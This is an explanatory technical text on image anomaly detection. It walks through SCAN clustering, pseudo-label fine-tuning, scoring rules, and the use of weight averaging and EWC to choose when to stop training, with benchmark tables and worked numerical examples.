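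Labels also help networks that already have good features. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted the features of a pre-trained vision transformer for two normal classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one anomalous class, automobiles. The frozen features separated the three groups well, but the automobiles got clearly higher anomaly scores only after the transformer was fine-tuned on the labels of the normal images.

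### How SCAN forms clusters

The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means, which alternates between assigning each image to the nearest of $K$ centers and moving each center to the average of its images. Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2020), in *SCAN*, applied it to contrastive features of CIFAR-10. With each cluster matched to one class, only 65.9% of images were in the right cluster, and the result varied a good deal from run to run. Their own method, SCAN, has three steps:

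1. Train a network with SimCLR, the contrastive method on which CSI builds, and find each image's 20 nearest neighbours in the resulting feature space. Most of these neighbours belong to the same class as the image.
2. Train a classifier with $K$ outputs to put each image in the same cluster as its neighbours, while keeping the clusters equal in size.
3. Select the images that the classifier assigns to a cluster with a probability above 99%, and train it to predict the same clusters for strongly altered copies of them. As the classifier becomes more confident, more images pass the threshold.

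Let $p(x)$ be the list of $K$ cluster probabilities for image $x$, let $\mathcal{N}(i)$ be the neighbours of image $i$, and let $\bar p_k$ be the average probability of cluster $k$ over all images. The second step minimises

$$L_{\text{SCAN}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \log\bigl(p(x_i)\cdot p(x_j)\bigr) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k , \qquad \lambda = 5 .$$

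The first term is small only when neighbours are confidently assigned to the same cluster. With two clusters, suppose an image has probabilities (0.9, 0.1). A neighbour with the same probabilities adds −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20 to the sum, and a neighbour with (0.1, 0.9) adds −log 0.18 ≈ 1.71. If both have (0.5, 0.5), their assignments match but are not confident, and the pair adds −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

The first term alone would reach its minimum, zero, if every image were put in one cluster with certainty. The second term prevents this because it is zero for a single cluster and falls to −5 log 10 ≈ −11.5 when the images are spread evenly over ten. SCAN therefore assumes that the classes are about equally common, as they are in CIFAR-10. It put 81.8% of that dataset's images in the right cluster after the second step and 87.6% after the third.

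### Passing the clusters to a second network

Cohen and colleagues, who released their method in 2021 and published it in 2022, run SCAN on the normal images and keep only the cluster assignments. They then take a separate pre-trained network, add a layer with one output per cluster, and fine-tune the whole network to minimise

$$L_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_{\tilde y_i}(x_i) ,$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the pseudo-label of image $i$ and $q_{\tilde y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives it. As with any classifier, a constant output is a poor solution. Fine-tuning lasts five epochs with a small step size, and the final weights are the average of those saved after each epoch. The added layer plays no part afterwards, and the detector uses the nearest-neighbour score.

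The main test used all of CIFAR-10, without labels, as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies. The following scores are for a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet.

| Adaptation on CIFAR-10 | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| None (frozen features) | 86.5 |
| Fine-tuning on k-means pseudo-labels | 87.3 |
| Running all of SCAN on the pre-trained network | 89.3 |
| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | 90.0 |
| Fine-tuning on SCAN pseudo-labels | 93.3 |

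Fine-tuning on SCAN's clusters halved the remaining error. The frozen baseline already used cosine similarity, so the gain did not come from scaling the features to unit length. Fine-tuning on k-means labels added less than a point, which suggests that cluster quality matters a lot.

Running SCAN on the pre-trained network and using the resulting features gave 89.3%, four points less than using separate networks for the clusters and the features. The score was 87.3% after the contrastive step and 83.4% after the clustering step, then rose to 89.3% in the last step. Cohen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to forgetting, in which a network trained at length on a new task loses what it learned in pre-training. They describe the result as worse than the initial features, but their figures show this was true only after the clustering step. Using two networks avoids most of this damage. Forgetting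 in the network that finds the clusters doesn't harm the features, because the detector uses only that network's labels, and the network that supplies the features needs only brief training.

An ImageNet ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the pseudo-labels scored 90.8%, only slightly more than the 90.2% from SCAN's own features, which were learned from CIFAR-10 alone. Without fine-tuning, the ImageNet features scored only 83.3%. The advantage of pre-training was larger when house numbers were the anomalies (98.6% against 94.3%) and with the larger ResNet-152.

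Cohen and colleagues also looked at the nearest neighbours of individual anomalies. Before fine-tuning, an anomaly's five nearest normal images came from several classes, each of which shared some attribute with it. After fine-tuning, the five nearest tended to come from a single class and to be less similar to the anomaly. Such an anomaly resembles a mixture of the normal classes, and the center loss handles that kind badly.

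### How close do pseudo-labels come to true labels?

With a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, pseudo-labels gave 96.7% on the same test. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the 98.4% that Fort and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning a similar network on the true labels. The true labels removed only about half of the remaining error, even though SCAN had put about 12% of the CIFAR-10 images in the wrong cluster.

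But the two results also differ in their scoring rules. Fort and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The same network reached 97.7% when the classifier's confidence was used instead, so some of the 1.7-point gap may come from the scoring rule. It is also unclear how much the pseudo-labels added, because Cohen and colleagues list no score for the frozen transformer on this test.

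They do give frozen scores for ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes. An ImageNet classifier would already have learned these classes from labels, so the detector used the image half of CLIP instead. (SCAN itself started from features trained on all of ImageNet without labels.)

| Anomalies, with ImageNet-30 as normal data | Frozen CLIP features | After fine-tuning on pseudo-labels | Change |
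|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 93.8 | 99.4 | +5.6 |
| Pets | 89.7 | 94.9 | +5.2 |
| Flowers | 93.2 | 98.3 | +5.1 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 90.3 | 94.4 | +4.1 |
| Dogs | 94.2 | 95.9 | +1.7 |
| Food | 95.7 | 96.4 | +0.7 |
| Places (scenes) | 96.7 | 96.1 | −0.6 |

Places is the only set on which adaptation lowered the score. The drop may be chance, since repeated runs on CIFAR-10 varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points. It may also be systematic, because the pseudo-labels divide the normal images by the objects they show, so training does not encourage the network to preserve features useful for recognizing scenery. The frozen features were already better at rejecting scenes than anything else in the table.

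### Splitting a class and merging two

Cohen and colleagues used ten clusters in all their main tests, including those on ImageNet-30, where each cluster therefore held three classes on average. They then varied the number of clusters, using CUB-200 images as the anomalies.

| Clusters for 30 classes | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 93.8 |
| 10 | 99.1 |
| 20 | 98.3 |
| 30 | 98.9 |

Setting the number of clusters to the true number of classes did no better than using a third as many. The differences between the three settings are also too small to rank them, since ten clusters scored 99.4% in the main comparison and 99.1% in this one. All three settings did far better than no adaptation.

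It may seem odd that merging classes did so little harm, when pulling classes together is what ruins the center loss. The pseudo-label loss works differently. If the added layer computes the score of cluster $k$ as $w_k \cdot f(x)$, the gradient of the loss for one image with respect to its features is

$$\nabla_f L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (q_k - y_k)\, w_k ,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the image's own cluster and 0 for the others. Training therefore pushes the features only along the weight vectors $w_k$. The gradient of the center loss is $2(f(x) - c)$, which pulls every entry toward the center.

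Suppose beetles have features (3, 2), moths (−3, 2) and wasps (0, −4), and the clustering has merged beetles with moths. With $w_1 = (0, 1)$ for the merged cluster and $w_2 = (0, -1)$ for wasps, the loss depends only on the second entry, so it does not directly change the first entry, which separates beetles from moths. An unrecorded species at (0, 2) is 3 units from its nearest neighbour. If the first entry shrank to zero for other reasons, the loss would stay the same, but the unrecorded species would have the same features as beetles and moths. The difference between merged classes can survive a short period of fine-tuning, but the loss does not preserve it.

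Using too many clusters can split a class, which tends to cause false alarms rather than the missed discoveries that tend to result from too few. For example, photographs of one beetle species might form two clusters, with views from above at (5, 1) and views from the side at (5, −1). Training pushes the two groups apart, perhaps to (5, 5) and (5, −5). A new photograph from an oblique angle, at (5, 0), was 1 unit from its nearest neighbour before training. If it stays in the middle, it is now 5 units away and may cause a false alarm. The species remains separate from the others, so an unrecorded species is no harder to detect than before.

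Van Gansbeke and colleagues found that SCAN still works well with too many clusters. When they divided CIFAR-10 into 20 clusters and matched each to its most suitable class, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 87.6% for ten clusters. Most clusters were therefore parts of a single class. On the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, doubling the number of clusters raised accuracy from 45.9% to 55.1%, though matching several clusters to one class makes a high score easier to reach. They suggest roughly estimating the number of classes and then choosing a larger number of clusters. For the animal species in a national park, for example, the estimate could come from local knowledge. Some clustering methods infer the number from the images.

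The ImageNet-30 test only partly answers the question. It never uses more clusters than there are true classes, or fewer than a third as many. Its anomalies are all birds, which are unlikely to look like a blend of two kinds of object merged into one cluster. If an archive of a thousand species were divided into ten clusters, each would hold about a hundred species, and an unrecorded insect could easily resemble a blend of several.

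### Wrong labels and the scoring rule

With true labels, Mahalanobis distance often works better than the alternatives. Each class has its own center, and a new image's score is its distance to the closest one. The classes may share one covariance matrix or have one each. With pseudo-labels, every misplaced image shifts its cluster's center and inflates the covariance. The effect is outsized because misplaced images usually lie far from the rest of their cluster and the covariance depends on squared distances.

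Suppose beetles have an average feature of (10, 0) and moths of (−10, 0). The photographs of each species are spread evenly over four positions, each 1 unit from the average, so the beetles are at (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). The variance within each species is 0.5 in both directions. If 10% of each species is given the other's label, the horizontal average of the "beetle" cluster moves from 10 to 8, and its horizontal variance rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 20² = 36.5. The average of the "moth" cluster moves from −10 to −8, and its variance rises by the same amount. The table gives the scores for two new photographs, one of a recorded beetle at (10, 2) and one of an unrecorded species at (0, 0).

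| Scoring rule | Recorded beetle | Unrecorded species |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, correct labels | 2.83 | 14.14 |
| Mahalanobis, 10% wrong labels | 2.85 | 1.32 |
| Nearest neighbour, any labels | 1.00 | 9.00 |

With one label in ten wrong, Mahalanobis scoring ranks the unrecorded species as more normal than the beetle. The nearest-neighbour scores don't change because the calculation doesn't use labels. Wrong labels can still harm a nearest-neighbour detector through fine-tuning, but Mahalanobis scoring also uses them to calculate its scores. Cohen and colleagues chose nearest neighbours for this reason, although they found the best rule varied between datasets.

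In practice, Mahalanobis scoring is more robust than this example suggests. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 detectors on classifiers that had learned from wrong labels. When people had mislabelled about 40% of the CIFAR-10 images, the best result for Mahalanobis scoring fell from 96.1% to 86.7%, and the best for nearest neighbours fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Both were among the most robust of the 20. Because these classifiers were trained on the wrong labels, their features may have spread the mislabelled images differently than in the example. Human mistakes may also do less damage than those of a clustering algorithm, which can misplace a whole group of similar images.

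*Task Agnostic and Post Hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2023) also uses Mahalanobis distance with clusters. It combines scores computed with several numbers of clusters, so nobody has to choose the best number.

### Archives with common and rare species

Equal-sized clusters fit most collections of wildlife photographs poorly. Suppose half of an archive shows one common beetle and the other half is split equally among nine rarer species. SCAN's second term is about −9.0 for ten clusters that match the species exactly, and −11.5 for ten equal clusters. This difference can outweigh some disagreement between neighbours, so training favours equal clusters. The common beetle would then fill five clusters, and each of the other five would have to mix at least two rare species. The detector would be prone to raising false alarms about the common beetle and missing unrecorded species that resemble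 the rare ones.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse on unbalanced data and expect better clustering algorithms to solve the problem. According to *SP²OT* (2024), early pseudo-labelling methods of this type fixed all clusters at the same size, but a newer one replaced that rule with a penalty that allows sizes to differ. A related method, *P²OT* (2024), improved clustering accuracy over earlier methods by 5.9 points on an unbalanced set of 100 iNaturalist classes and by 3.4 points on a set of 500. One of the earlier methods, SPICE, broke down on unbalanced data. Better clustering doesn't guarantee an equal improvement in anomaly detection.

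### When the clusters follow the wrong differences

SCAN's first step trains the network to match random crops of the same photograph. This works well when a single object fills the middle of the picture, because most crops then show part of it. In a photograph of a meadow, one crop may show a beetle and another only grass, and matching them teaches the network to ignore the beetle. Cohen and colleagues say that their method, like most others that learn without labels, is weak on such scenes and on fine-grained classes, which a species service has to tell apart. On the full ImageNet dataset, Van Gansbeke and colleagues found that SCAN tended to confuse related classes, such as two breeds of dog or different primates.

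Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that no method without labels can avoid this problem in general. They proved that if an image's class is statistically independent of everything the network needs for its training task, the most compact features that suffice for the task contain no information about the class. Real networks retain more information than the task requires, so the result describes an extreme case. To test how close real networks come to it, Yang and colleagues held out a random quarter of the classes in three datasets as anomalies and trained networks from scratch on the rest.

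| Method (AUROC, %) | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR with nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Rotation prediction with nearest neighbours | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |

A network can match two crops of a face by recognising the person, without learning much about expressions. Clustering its features would probably group the photographs by person too, and fine-tuning on those clusters would make the detector less sensitive to expressions. Yang and colleagues did not test pseudo-labels. They also did not test features pre-trained with labels, which may retain more of the relevant differences. SimCLR did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where classes look more distinct.

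The choice of image alterations partly determines what the clusters are based on. Cohen and colleagues suggest that someone who cares about colour could choose alterations that produce clusters based on colour. Alternatively, *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes a method that uses class names. It assigns each normal image to the class name CLIP considers most similar, then trains a single linear layer on frozen features to predict these pseudo-labels. A service could do this with a checklist of recorded species, even if nobody had sorted the photographs.

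Class names help only if CLIP has learned to connect them with the right visual differences. Yang and colleagues also tested CLIPN, a CLIP-based detector that uses the names of the normal classes. With its best scoring rule for each dataset, CLIPN reached 81.1% on cars and 84.9% on food, better than the classifier trained with labels, but only 58.7% on facial expressions. They attribute this gap to the captions in the training data, which often gave a car's make and model, while a picture captioned "angry" might show only a fist.

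## How can training be stopped at the right moment without any anomalies to test on?

Fine-tuning a pre-trained network often improves detection for a while and then makes it worse. The best time to stop is when the AUROC peaks, but calculating an AUROC requires anomalies, and a species service has only photographs of recorded species.

Reiss and Hoshen point out that networks trained from scratch don't have this problem, because they start with random features. A pre-trained network can lose features that already separate many kinds of content.

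### What a user can see during training

The training loss doesn't show when detection peaks. The center loss, for example, keeps falling until the features have collapsed completely.

People training a classifier usually hold back some labelled images and stop once accuracy on them begins to fall. Holding back normal images doesn't help here. When Reiss and colleagues trained PANDA on a class of CIFAR-100, only the relative distances of the anomalies rose and fell with the AUROC, so a user who monitored normal images alone would have seen no change when the AUROC peaked.

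Reiss and Hoshen plotted the AUROC during training for several losses, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Training objective | Course of the AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard contrastive loss | Collapses very quickly |
| Center loss | Rises at first, then falls after a few epochs until the features are uninformative |
| Center loss with PANDA's weight penalty | Also collapses, but later |
| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | Stays above both versions of PANDA throughout and falls much more slowly |

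The turning point also depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean-shifted loss began to harm detection sooner when the normal data had few classes. The owner of an unsorted archive doesn't know how many classes it contains, so a stopping point that worked on another collection may be wrong for this one.

### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

Reiss and colleagues tried three remedies for collapse in PANDA, and the simplest was to train for the same number of steps on every dataset. They used 2,300 batches of 32 images, or 73,600 images counting repeats. This comes to about 15 epochs for a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images, 7 for a Cats vs Dogs class with 10,000, and 113 for an average DIOR class with 649. The rule assumes that collapse depends on how often the weights change rather than how often the network sees each image.

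They chose a short schedule because training without a penalty usually reached higher peak performance than training with one, but its performance collapsed earlier. They could see this only because their test sets contained anomalies. Anyone who reuses their schedule length assumes that the new dataset resembles those test sets.

The fixed schedule improved on frozen features for four of five datasets. On Cats vs Dogs, however, the AUROC fell from 96.0% to 91.9%, even though the network had seen each image only about seven times. Reiss and colleagues report severe collapse on some classes. The Cats vs Dogs score is the average of only two classes, so if one had stayed at 97%, the other would have fallen to about 87%.

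### Choosing a checkpoint for each image

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training. PANDA's second remedy keeps a series of checkpoints and lets each new image determine which one to use. Let $d_t(x)$ be the nearest-neighbour distance of image $x$ at checkpoint $t$, and let $\bar d_t$ be the typical distance for normal images at that checkpoint. The score is

$$s(x) = \max_t \frac{d_t(x)}{\bar d_t} .$$

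Dividing by $\bar d_t$ is necessary because all distances shrink during training. To estimate $\bar d_t$, Reiss and colleagues split the training images and measure the distances from 10% of them to the other 90%. Without the split, every training image would be its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

The following invented distances show how this works. The ratio to the typical distance is in brackets.

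| Checkpoint | Typical normal distance | Recorded beetle | Unrecorded wasp | Unrecorded moth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 10 | 11 (1.1) | 15 (1.5) | 18 (1.8) |
| Epoch 10 | 5 | 5.5 (1.1) | 10 (2.0) | 7 (1.4) |
| Epoch 15 | 2 | 2.2 (1.1) | 3 (1.5) | 2.4 (1.2) |
| Epoch 20 | 0.5 | 0.55 (1.1) | 0.6 (1.2) | 0.55 (1.1) |
| Final score | | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

By epoch 20 the features have nearly collapsed, and the moth looks as normal as the beetle. The moth's maximum score comes from epoch 5 and the wasp's from epoch 10, so using the maximum with a threshold of 1.6 flags both.

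Taking the maximum can also raise the scores of normal images, and each extra checkpoint makes this more likely. If the beetle's ratio jumped to 1.9 at epoch 15 and stayed at 1.1 at the other checkpoints, its final score would be 1.9, higher than the moth's.

The method also takes a lot of computation to run. Reiss and colleagues saved a checkpoint every five epochs and used those saved during the first 150,000 training images, counting repeats. For a CIFAR-10 class this gives six checkpoints, so each new photograph has to pass through six copies of a large network. For an average DIOR class it would give about 46.

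### Elastic weight consolidation

PANDA's main variant adds a penalty for changing the pre-trained weights, called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its original value, and it grows faster for weights that mattered more in pre-training. Reiss and colleagues took EWC from research on continual learning, which tries to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones.

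Let $\theta_{0,i}$ be the value of weight $i$ before fine-tuning and $\theta_i$ its current value. The training objective is

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = L_{\text{center}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2 , \qquad \lambda = 10^4 ,$$

where the stiffness $F_i$ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{ImageNet}}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right] .$$

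The derivative measures how strongly a small change in the weight would change the classification loss on an ImageNet photograph. Squaring it and averaging over many photographs gives $F$, which is large for weights the classifier is sensitive to. Suppose one weight has $F = 0.01$ and another has $F = 0.0001$. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the penalty, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.005. Training therefore mostly changes the weights that matter least to ImageNet classification.

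Estimating the Fisher values takes 100 batches of ImageNet images and only has to be done once. Fine-tuning then requires no ImageNet images, whereas joint training would require them at every step.

With the EWC penalty, Reiss and colleagues trained for 7,800 batches, more than three times as long as without it. But Reiss and Hoshen's curves show that EWC only postpones the collapse. The user still has to choose how long to train, and also how strong to make the penalty.

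The next table compares the three remedies with frozen features. All figures are average AUROC in percent, with one normal class at a time.

| Dataset | Frozen features | Fixed number of steps | Checkpoint chosen per image | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | 94.1 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
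| Cats vs Dogs | 96.0 | 91.9 | 95.7 | 97.3 |
| DIOR | 93.0 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Average | 94.0 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

On Cats vs Dogs, choosing a checkpoint per image recovered most of the performance lost under the fixed schedule, but only EWC scored higher than frozen features. On CIFAR-100 and DIOR, EWC had the lowest score of the three, probably because it also limited useful changes. A user without anomalies couldn't tell which remedy suited a particular archive, but EWC is the safest choice on this evidence because it never scored below frozen features.

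Reiss and colleagues replaced the Fisher values with equal weights and got results similar to those of the fixed schedule. Deecke and colleagues found the opposite when training against outliers, where an equal penalty worked better than the Fisher version. The two losses may need different protection, because a constant output minimizes the center loss but is a poor solution for a classifier.

### Averaging the checkpoints

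In the pseudo-label method, too, fine-tuning can erase pre-trained knowledge, and Cohen and colleagues found that the best epoch was hard to identify without anomalies. Their solution was to average the weights from all the epochs:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t , \qquad T = 5 .$$

The result is a single network, so scoring a photograph takes no longer than before. The scores below use CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies.

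| Network | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.5 |
| After epoch 1 | 92.9 |
| After epoch 2 | 88.9 |
| After epoch 3 | 92.9 |
| After epoch 4 | 92.6 |
| After epoch 5 | 92.3 |
| Average of the five sets of weights | 93.3 |

Picking an epoch at random would have given 91.9% on average, and stopping after epoch 2 would have scored 4.4 points below the averaged network. The averaged network also beat the best single epoch, but only by 0.4 points, about the standard deviation between repeated runs, so its main benefit is avoiding a badly chosen epoch.

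Averaging the weights across epochs smooths out fluctuations but does not remove steady drift. If a weight takes the values 1.2, 0.7, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2 after successive epochs, the average is 1.0. If it rises steadily through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 3, the same as stopping after epoch 3. So when training drifts toward collapse, averaging has much the same effect as stopping earlier, and the total length of training still matters. In this test, all five epochs did better than frozen features, so the training was short enough for averaging to work.

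### A short schedule for tables of data

*Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) combines averaging with the center loss. The method is applied to table rows, such as bank transactions or patient records, and starts from TabPFN, a network trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. Cohen had also worked on PANDA and the pseudo-label method.

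Their method, FOCUS (fine-tuned one-class unsupervised scoring), minimises a weighted center loss over each batch of rows:

$$L_{\text{FOCUS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \lVert f(x_i) - c \rVert^2}{\sum_i w_i} .$$

The trust weight $w_i$ is small for rows far from their neighbours, since these may be unnoticed anomalies. The center $c$ is the weighted average of the frozen features. FOCUS calculates the weights and the center once, before training. If it kept updating the weights, the network could lower its loss by giving less weight to rows that were still far from $c$.

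FOCUS trains for two epochs on every dataset, without a validation set or early stopping, and the final network averages the weights saved after each epoch. On 47 datasets with clean training data, FOCUS reached an average AUROC of 85.9%, compared with 85.2% for the frozen version of the method, and improved the score on 31 datasets. When the training data contained anomalies, the average rose from 79.7% to 80.0%. These gains are small, and a nearest-neighbour detector using the table's original columns scored 85.1% on clean data.

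Bershtman and Cohen also varied the training settings one at a time. These results come from a single run per dataset, so they differ slightly from the main ones.

| Setting | AUROC, clean training data (%) | AUROC, anomalies in training data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| FOCUS as proposed | 86.0 | 81.0 |
| One epoch | 85.9 | 80.9 |
| Three epochs, averaged | 85.8 | 81.1 |
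| Two epochs, no averaging | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| Step size ten times smaller | 86.2 | 80.6 |
| Step size ten times larger | 66.1 | 79.2 |
| All 24 layer blocks trained | 83.1 | 77.8 |

Averaging made almost no difference here, and neither did an extra epoch. Step size and the number of trainable blocks mattered far more. A step size ten times too small reduced performance by at most 0.4 points, while one ten times too large reduced it by almost 20 on clean data. Training every block produced a worse detector than leaving the network frozen.

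FOCUS normally trains 12 blocks on clean data and 6 when the data may contain anomalies. Using the 6-block setting on clean data gave 85.0%, which removed the whole benefit of fine-tuning. Training only 3 blocks scored within half a point of the proposed setting on both kinds of data, so it would be a reasonable choice when it isn't known whether an archive is clean.

The advice to change few layers and take small steps probably applies to images, because FOCUS and PANDA use nearly the same loss. PANDA also did worse when Reiss and colleagues trained all four blocks of the ResNet instead of the last two. Averaging is worth using on images too, since it adds little work and helped the pseudo-label method.

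The two-epoch schedule is less likely to carry over. FOCUS trains for a fixed number of epochs, so it makes few weight updates on a small dataset, whereas PANDA makes the same number of updates whatever the dataset's size. The smallest table in the FOCUS tests has 80 rows, which leaves at most 56 for training on clean data. With batches of 32, two epochs give four updates, compared with PANDA's 2,300. FOCUS was probably safer partly because it changed the network so little, which would also explain its small gains.

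### What happens when researchers choose the best checkpoint

Researchers who test a detector have anomalies, so they can report the best score reached at any point during training. A user without anomalies can't tell when to stop to get that score. If a detector's score starts at 90%, rises to 92% and then falls to 75%, the published score may be 92%, while a user who trains until the loss stops falling gets 75%.

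Random variation inflates the best score further. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good but their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, about the variation between runs of the pseudo-label method. The best of the ten would score about 0.7 points above the average by luck alone. Checkpoints from a single run resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller, but many of the reported gains from these methods are also under a point. If the frozen network counts as one of the checkpoints, the best score can't fall below the frozen network's, so adaptation can never appear harmful.

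Zhang and colleagues report using the best checkpoint for each rival method in their comparison. They measured PANDA and the mean-shifted loss every ten epochs and adjusted the learning rate, which controls the step size, so that performance would rise at first. For the pseudo-label method, they tried five numbers of clusters, from 10 to 500, and kept the one with the best result. They trained their own method, which pulls each image toward its fixed nearest neighbours, until its loss stopped falling. Choosing checkpoints this way favoured the rivals, which makes a win for the new method more convincing but also makes the rivals look more useful than they would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues note that PANDA's small gains on data with several classes came from a slight early rise followed by a rapid fall; a user with no anomalies to test on would have needed luck to stop in time.

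Cohen and colleagues also used test results to choose the training length for a competing method, the mean-shifted loss. They trained with it for 5, 10 and 100 epochs and reported the best result. Their own method used a fixed schedule and averaged weights and still scored 3.3 points higher, so choosing on test data can't explain its lead.

The 25-epoch schedule for the mean-shifted loss is harder to judge. Reiss and Hoshen report that stopping there usually gives very close to the best possible accuracy, which they could know only by measuring accuracy on test anomalies during training. Their CIFAR-10 score may therefore benefit from a stopping point that suits CIFAR-10. A fairer test would set the schedule using some datasets and report results on others. Because Reiss and colleagues trained PANDA for 2,300 batches on every dataset, its failure on Cats vs Dogs was visible. Choosing the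 best checkpoint for that dataset could have hidden the failure.

One alternative is to use synthetic anomalies to choose the checkpoint, as an industrial inspection system did in 2026, but this works only if real anomalies resemble the synthetic ones.

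## What happens as the number of normal classes grows from one to a thousand?

With one class of CIFAR-10 as normal data, PANDA, the angular center loss and the mean-shifted loss all beat frozen features. Reiss and Hoshen also ran the reverse test, in which each class in turn is the anomaly and the other nine, without labels, are the normal data. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for both tests and includes CSI, the contrastive method that trains from scratch, for comparison.

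| Features on CIFAR-10 | One normal class | Nine normal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, original length | 92.5 | 76.2 |
| Frozen, unit length | 95.8 | 80.4 |
| PANDA (center loss) | 96.2 | 78.5 |
| Angular center loss | 96.8 | 78.0 |
| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | 97.2 | 85.3 |
| CSI | 94.3 | 79.0 |

Whether PANDA helped with nine normal classes depends on the baseline. It scored 2.3 points higher than frozen features at their original length, but 1.9 points lower than the same features scaled to unit length. *Transformaly* (Cohen and Avidan, 2021) compares the same PANDA score with a frozen score of 71.7%, which makes the gain 6.8 points. That frozen score was apparently taken from Bergman and colleagues, whose default ResNet has 101 layers, while Reiss and Hoshen's has 152.

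Features scaled to unit length are the right baseline for someone choosing a detector, since scaling takes no training. The angular center loss gives the cleanest test of the one-center assumption, because it and its baseline both use unit-length features. It added 1.0 point with one normal class but lost 2.4 points with nine. The mean-shifted loss added 4.9 points with nine classes, removing a quarter of the remaining error.

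### Why the frozen scores fell too

Without any training, the frozen features lost about 16 points between the two arrangements. Cohen and Avidan attribute such losses to "pre-training confusion", in which the original network places two different classes in the same region of feature space. A plot of ResNet features for CIFAR-10 shows cats and dogs mixed together.

Such a confusion lowers the AUROC far more when most classes are normal. Suppose the features can't separate cats from dogs but separate every other pair of the ten classes perfectly. With cats as the only normal class, dogs are one ninth of the anomalies, so the AUROC is (8 × 100 + 50)/9 ≈ 94.4%. The same holds for dogs, and the average over all ten classes is 98.9%. If cats are instead the anomaly and the other nine classes are normal, every cat lands among the dogs and scores like a normal image, so the AUROC is about 50%.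 The same again holds for dogs, and the average falls to 90%, which is nine times the error of the first test with the same features.

We therefore learn little about adaptation from how far a method's performance falls between the two arrangements. It is more useful to compare the method with frozen features in the same test.

### Tests by other groups

PANDA, the mean-shifted loss, the pseudo-label method and the nearest-neighbour baseline all came from one research group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The closest work to an independent replication is by Cohen and Avidan of Tel Aviv University, who held out each class of three further datasets in turn, again without labels for the remaining classes.

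| Dataset | Normal classes | Frozen | PANDA | Mean-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (broad classes) | 19 of 20 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 67.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9 of 10 | 77.6 | 79.5 | 72.3 |
| DIOR (aerial photographs) | 18 of 19 | 81.1 | 86.9 | 90.1 |

On CIFAR-100, PANDA scored 8.5 points below frozen features, the largest drop from adaptation in any of these many-class tests. A center loss would be expected to do badly here, especially because each broad class combines five narrower ones, so the normal data spans 95 kinds of object. But the mean-shifted loss also scored more than 3 points below frozen features, on data that should have suited it, and it dropped over 5 points on Fashion-MNIST.

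On DIOR, by contrast, pulling 18 classes toward a single center improved detection by almost 6 points, and the mean-shifted loss removed nearly half the remaining error. Aerial photographs look unlike most of ImageNet, so the frozen features probably vary a good deal in ways that are irrelevant to every class in the dataset. Training can reduce this variation before training damages the differences between classes. If this is right, how much a dataset differs from the pre-training data can matter more than its number of classes.

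These results also have limits, because Cohen and Avidan were proposing a competing method and give no training lengths for the methods they compared it with. Their method scored only 66.7% on DIOR, well below the frozen baseline. They again attribute this low score to confusion in the pre-trained network.

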